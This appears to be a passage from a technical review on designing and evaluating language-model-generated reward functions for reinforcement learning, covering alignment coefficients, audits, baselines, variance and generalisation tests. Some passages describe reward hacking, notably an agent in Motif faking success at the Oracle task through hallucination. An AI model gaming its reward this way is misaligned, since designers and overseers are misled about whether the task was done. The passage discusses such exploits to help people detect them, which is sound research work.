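The task reward puts four pairs in the same order as the owner does, reverses one and ties one, so σ = (4 − 1) ÷ √(6 × 5), or 0.55. With the bonus, five pairs are in the owner's order and one is tied, and σ rises to 0.91.

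The coefficient needs no "true" reward to compare against. It also stays the same under potential-based shaping if all episodes start from the same distribution of states, which Muslimani and colleagues prove for tasks that never end. Such shaping is harmless, so a measure that changed under it would give different scores to equivalent rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the coefficient to pairs that a person has already compared, so a designer can reuse one set of answers to test many candidate rewards.

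Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions, with and without the coefficient. The coefficient raised their success at choosing rewards that produced good policies by 41%, and 82% preferred having it. The study is small and covers one simple environment, but it shows that people can have trouble judging a reward from its formula alone.

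A reward with a high coefficient can still have a serious fault. If it ranks 99 of 100 pairs as the owner does and reverses one, σ is 0.98, even if the reversed pair is the one about the door. The coefficient also covers only the episodes that people have ranked. Nobody would have thought to include an episode with a hallucinated Oracle before an agent had found one, so a designer should add episodes from trained agents and recalculate the coefficient.

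### An audit before relying on the agent

The designer can start with measures of behaviour that are not used in training. In the Oracle task, recording the dungeon level at the moment of success would have exposed the hallucination trick immediately. For a text game, the measures should include several kinds of harm, because an agent may do less of one kind and more of another. These measures cover only behaviour that somebody thought to count. They also stop being independent if the designer uses them to choose between rewards, so some should stay unused until the end.

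The next check is to replay the episodes with the highest reward, where an exploit is most likely to appear, along with a random sample. Watching 50 random episodes gives a 92% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of them, but only a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.1%. Viewers also need to see the agent's full condition. In Motif, the screen showed the Oracle, and the main warning that the agent was hallucinating was the word "Hallu" in the status line.

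The designer should then train agents on the task reward alone, the language model's reward alone, and the two combined, using several wordings of the prompt. Three wordings with five runs each require 15 runs for the language model's reward and 15 for the combination, plus five for the task reward. At Motif's speed of about 14 hours per billion steps, 35 runs of a billion steps each would take about 20 days on one machine. A first pass may therefore need shorter runs, though these may miss an exploit that only a more skilled agent can carry out. The designer should compare behaviour as well as scores, because two agents can succeed equally often in different ways. Varying the wording also won't reveal a bias that the language model shows under every wording, such as a preference for long messages, though a second language model might.

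Finally, people who don't know the rewards should compare pairs of episodes from all of these agents. The designer can calculate the coefficient from their answers and review every pair where the reward gives a different ranking. Some comparisons should show whole episodes, because a hallucinated success would look real in a clip of the ending. If the designer uses the answers to improve the reward, checking the next version requires new comparisons, preferably of episodes recorded after the new agent has had time to find its own shortcuts.

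## Measuring gains in learning speed and generalisation

An agent guided by a language model can appear to learn quickly for reasons unrelated to the model. It may have had more practice than the agent it is compared with, or the researchers may have tuned that other agent badly. For a fair test, researchers have to rule out both explanations before attributing the faster learning to the model's knowledge.

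### Choosing the baselines

The first baseline is the same agent without the language model's knowledge. It should have the same algorithm, network and settings, and also the same information about the task. Jain and Grossmann's hints, for example, lost much of their advantage on the hardest task once all the agents had the written instruction.

The second is an exploration bonus, which rewards novelty and needs no language model. It has to be tuned. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the researchers first fixed the weight of random network distillation at 0.1. They later tried three weights on the key-and-door puzzle, with ten runs each:

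| Puzzle | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 100% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

At its original weight, the bonus appears to severely harm PPO's performance on an easy puzzle that PPO solves without it. At a weight of 0.01, the bonus does no harm. PPO does not solve the larger puzzle at any of the three weights tested, so tuning the bonus does not weaken the case for the language model on that puzzle.

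The third baseline is a hand-written reward. It did far worse than Claude Haiku 4.5's refined rewards on KeyCorridor but slightly better on DoorKey-8×8, where the model's contribution was to save a person some work.

### Counting all the practice

Refinement used up to three trial runs of 500 episodes each before the final 3,000 episodes. Because the trial runs also count as practice, the researchers also trained agents without shaping for 4,500 episodes. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward and staying upright, the matched total was 1,600 episodes.

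| Task | No shaping, usual training | No shaping, extended training | Refined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8, success | 2.3% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor, success | 11.7% | 12.9% | 86.7% |
| Hopper, return | 453 | 882 | 525 |

Extra practice explains all of the gain on Hopper but almost none of it on the two puzzles. On Hopper, refinement seems to raise the return by 16% over the usual baseline, to 525, but longer training with the ordinary reward nearly doubles the return. The 525 was reached with the original refinement method, which gave false warnings of reward hacking. The corrected version reached only 472, with 1,000 episodes of final training.

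Extended training also raised the success rate of agents with a one-shot reward on KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 54.8%. This removes over 40% of the apparent gap between one-shot and refined rewards, but results on this task vary so much that chance may account for part of the change.

Episodes vary in length, so agents trained for the same number of episodes can get different amounts of practice. In DoorKey-8×8, a failing agent uses all 640 steps while a skilled one needs about 20, so the unshaped agents had far more practice than the table suggests. In Hopper, better agents get more practice per episode because an episode ends when the robot falls. Reporting steps as well as episodes avoids this problem.

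The probes also count as practice when measuring learning speed. The paper's chart of episodes needed to reach 80% success leaves them out, so a refined reward that used all three probes reduces total practice only if it saves more than 1,500 episodes on that chart.

Measures of sample efficiency should count demonstrations as well as practice episodes. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a program that predicts how an environment behaves, and a planner used the program to choose actions. The paper describes this method as up to 330 times more sample-efficient than standard baselines, because it practised for three episodes and the reinforcement learning agents practised for 1,000. The method and the agents also each received ten recorded demonstrations, so the totals are 13 and 1,010 episodes,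 a ratio of about 78. This is still a very large saving, but the researchers had picked the demonstrations to cover informative parts of each task.

A method that gets several attempts at writing a reward should be compared with a baseline that gets as many. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, one control generated three independent rewards, probed each and trained an agent on the best. It scored 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. Refinement also scored 24.3% on UnlockPickup, and the differences on the other two tasks weren't statistically significant. In a second control, Haiku wrote two rewards and then two revisions without specific warnings, using as many calls and episodes as refinement. This control averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement. These differences weren't significant either, but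 they give no reason to prefer refinement with specific warnings to a small search.

Model calls usually cost little in such experiments. The researchers estimate $9.49 for 462 successful responses, or about 2 cents each. Failed calls should still be reported, since DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29 attempts rejected while producing 80 usable reward functions.

Computing time can matter more than the number of training steps. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to decide which stored experiences an agent should learn from again, which slowed training by about 12% per step. On one robot task, the agent needed 12.4% fewer steps than a strong baseline to reach the same success rate, but because each step took longer, it saved only 1.9% of the time.

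### Variation between rewards and between training runs

Results also depend on two kinds of luck. A language model can write a different reward each time, and PPO can produce a different agent from the same reward, because the agent's initial weights and its exploration are partly random. If J is an agent's success rate after training and f is the generated reward, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(J) = \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J \mid f]\big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(J \mid f)\big]$$

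The first term is the variation between rewards and the second is the variation between training runs on the same reward.

On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation of success rates across ten agents trained on one of Haiku's rewards was 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers instead fixed the random seed, which determines the random numbers in training, and trained agents on ten different rewards, it was 47.5 points.

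Ten runs on one reward therefore give a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √10, or about 0.1 points. But their average describes only that reward, and the next one Haiku writes could easily be 50 points better or worse. Ten rewards with one run each measure how well the method works in general, but their standard error is 47.5 ÷ √10, or about 15 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 34 points either side of the average. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 90 rewards.

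With m rewards and n agents trained on each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{mn}}$$

where σ_f is the standard deviation between rewards and σ_t the one between training runs. A hundred training runs spread over ten rewards leave the standard error at 15 points. The same hundred runs on a hundred different rewards bring it down to 4.8. To estimate how well a method works on average, a designer should generate a new reward for every run, and at 2 cents per response this adds almost nothing to the cost. Repeated runs on one reward are for deciding whether to use that particular reward.

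An average can also mislead when the rewards differ this much. One-shot rewards on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3% success, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. If every agent either always succeeded or always failed, the standard deviation would be about 52. Most of the rewards must therefore have worked very well or hardly at all, so the share that worked is more informative than the average.

The first estimate of variation uses a single fixed reward and the second uses a single fixed seed, and together they can exceed the total variance. On the simulated robots, the variance between training runs was 124% to 440% of the total variance. The researchers therefore used a crossed design on four tasks, training an agent on every combination of five rewards and five seeds. In Reacher, a simulated arm has to touch a target.

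| Task | Due to the reward | Due to the seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The seed column covers only effects that a seed has on all five rewards alike, so the 0% for KeyCorridor doesn't mean that training luck is harmless there. If a seed helps with one reward and hurts with another, the difference goes into the remainder, and one run per combination isn't enough to separate it from other noise. The intervals for the reward's share are also wide, from 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor. Only the DoorKey result is firm enough to guide a designer. The low share for Hopper fits the finding that its agents needed longer training more than a better reward.

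Ma and colleagues' five training runs with each final Eureka reward are of the narrower kind, so the evidence for the search method comes mainly from its success across many of the 29 tasks. They also scored each run by its best result at any of ten checkpoints, which overstates how well an agent performs if its results fluctuate. In Sharony and colleagues' experiments, for example, one baseline on a 16-by-16 key-and-door puzzle reached 80% at its best but 76% at the end of training.

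Other kinds of generated code vary in the same way. Six and colleagues sent a model the same request 50 times, and it returned a fully correct program 36% of the time. At that rate, three requests have a 74% chance of producing at least one correct program, so the result of a single request is weak evidence of the model's ability.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Researchers use "generalisation" for several different tests:

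| What changes | Example in the key-and-door puzzle | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The key and door are in new places | The agent did not memorise a route |
| Objects | A locked chest takes the place of the door | The agent can use knowledge about chests, if it has to understand the word |
| Task | The agent has to leave the key beside the goal | The agent can put its skills and knowledge to a new use |
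| Rules | A ball opens the door and the key does nothing | The agent can learn something that contradicts its expectations |

A new layout is a poor test of the language model's knowledge, because everything the model learned in training about the puzzle still applies. New objects test that knowledge only if their meaning matters to the task, and the meaning of the invented names in GLAM's tests did not. New tasks are a better test, provided they are not in the public benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested unseen colours and tasks, but only within MiniGrid, which is a public benchmark.

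A model can be right about a benchmark because of general knowledge or because it memorised material about the benchmark in training. In MiniGrid, it may favour opening a door because doors generally have to be open before anyone can go through, or because its training text included MiniGrid's code and published solutions. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to win at NetHack, but memory of a benchmark won't help an agent that will work in a private warehouse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* acknowledges uncertainty about whether its models had encountered MiniGrid in training.

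The cleanest test of background knowledge is a new, unpublished environment that obeys ordinary rules. If changing the rules of a known benchmark lowers performance, the model was relying on the usual rules, but it may have learned them from the benchmark or from everyday text.

### Eureka's argument from the training cut-off

Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data was unlikely to contain much about their tasks, because the data ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around or after then. This is a reasonable argument against direct copying, since the data probably did not include the official reward code for the 20 two-handed tasks in Dexterity, which dates from 2022.

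The language model's training cut-off date is weaker evidence against memorisation for the nine Isaac tasks. Balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated humanoid run were standard problems long before 2021, and reward code for earlier versions was public. The cut-off date rules out memory of a particular file, but the model may still remember the same task from another simulator. Eureka's larger gains on the complex Dexterity tasks are therefore reassuring, as is its result on pen spinning, a task the researchers devised themselves, in which a simulated hand learned to spin a pen through many cycles.

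The argument also no longer holds for newer models, which may have trained on the benchmarks and on Eureka's solutions to them, because Ma and colleagues committed to publishing their prompts and generated rewards. The same doubt applies to Chang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of search methods on Isaac tasks. Their ranking of the methods may still be fair, because every method used Qwen3-Max, but the scores can't show how well that model would write rewards for an unfamiliar robot.

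### Hiding and reversing familiar meanings

A study of human players is a good model for testing what prior knowledge contributes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game in which the player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They changed the game's appearance without changing its structure, reward or shortest solution. Each version had 120 players, who were not told the goal and could play only once.

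| Version | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Reversed meanings, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks. The order in which people reached the objects is a useful measure because it shows how background knowledge helped. People who recognised a key and a door could infer what the game would reward.

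The plain blocks might have made the game harder to see as well as to interpret. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent had no knowledge of keys or enemies, and hiding their meanings did not significantly affect it. But it took nearly twice as long when objects of the same kind no longer looked alike, probably because its network is built to exploit visual similarity. The averages include only successful runs.

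Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, a robot and a princess were visible and other rewards were hidden. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a randomly acting agent earned almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Altered environments for agents guided by language models

Sharony and colleagues applied this design to reinforcement learning. Their agent stores its experience and learns from samples of it. A vision-language model checks whether each 32-frame clip of this experience shows success at a goal or part of one, and the agent revisits the approved clips more often. The agent receives a symbolic description of the key-and-door puzzle, not the images, so the researchers could change the model's images without changing the puzzle or the agent's observations.

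With ordinary images, the agent succeeded almost every time. When the researchers swapped the pictures, drawing keys as lava or doors as boxes, it learned more slowly and succeeded less often. When they replaced the recognisable objects with abstract patterns, the agent lost the advantage the model had given it over prioritised replay, a standard method that favours experiences where the agent's value estimate was most wrong.

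Abstract patterns could also make events harder to see, and this test had no equivalent of the check with an agent without prior knowledge. The swapped pictures are better evidence that meaning matters, since lava and boxes remain easy to tell apart. Neither version shows whether the model understood keys in general or recognised MiniGrid's drawings of them. Redrawing the key in a different but recognisable style would help to show which.

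Most other tests of this kind concern language models that act or plan themselves. *Mars* (2024) changes the rules of Crafter. It first tested GPT-4 on the ordinary game with 72 multiple-choice questions, and the model answered 81% correctly. Performance then dropped in the altered worlds. Reminding the model of Crafter's usual rules made it do worse when the changes affected which items a task requires. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), which gave another agent five episodes to learn on Mars, notes that the altered worlds can also have different terrain and survival settings.

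*ADAM* (2024) is more encouraging. Its agent runs experiments to learn what causes what, and with a GPT-4 model it still did well in environments modified to make prior knowledge less useful. With a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, it did worse, even after the model was fine-tuned on facts about the environment. The comparison changes both the model and its knowledge, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it suggests that an agent that can experiment can manage without much prior knowledge.

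Such tests are rare for reinforcement learning agents. GLAM's swapped turning commands and the altered Wordle rules in Klissarov and colleagues' work are partial examples. There seems to be no published test that hides and then reverses meanings for a method like Eureka or Motif while keeping everything else the same. The claim that these agents learn faster because the model understands the environment is therefore plausible but largely untested.

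### Running such a test

The key-and-door puzzle would suit a test of generated reward code. The language model would write the code from three versions of the puzzle's description: the usual one, one that replaces the names of objects and actions with letters, and one that attaches familiar names to the wrong things. A program would translate the names back before training, so the agent would always face the same puzzle.

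*Lomekwi* (2026) compared three kinds of label over 40 episodes each with Claude Opus, and single letters worked best. Invented words such as "varmkey" led the model to make up a fantasy game, including a "rune-sphere" that did not exist, and random strings were hard to handle reliably. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) replaces names with symbols but keeps the types of objects and the relations between them, so that only the meaning is lost.

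The renaming has to be thorough. When Six and colleagues gave generic names only to the classes in their description of the environment, the resulting programs did not detectably change, but performance fell when they withheld more of the meaning. If the prompt calls the key "A" but still has an action called "unlock", the model can infer that "A" is a key.

If rewards written from letters work as well as ordinary ones, the model's knowledge of keys and doors did not produce the gain. If they do worse, the difference estimates how much that knowledge contributed. Detecting that difference requires enough rewards. With a standard deviation of 47.5 points and ten rewards per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 21 points, so even a drop of 40 points could be due to chance. Forty rewards per version would reduce the standard error to about 11.
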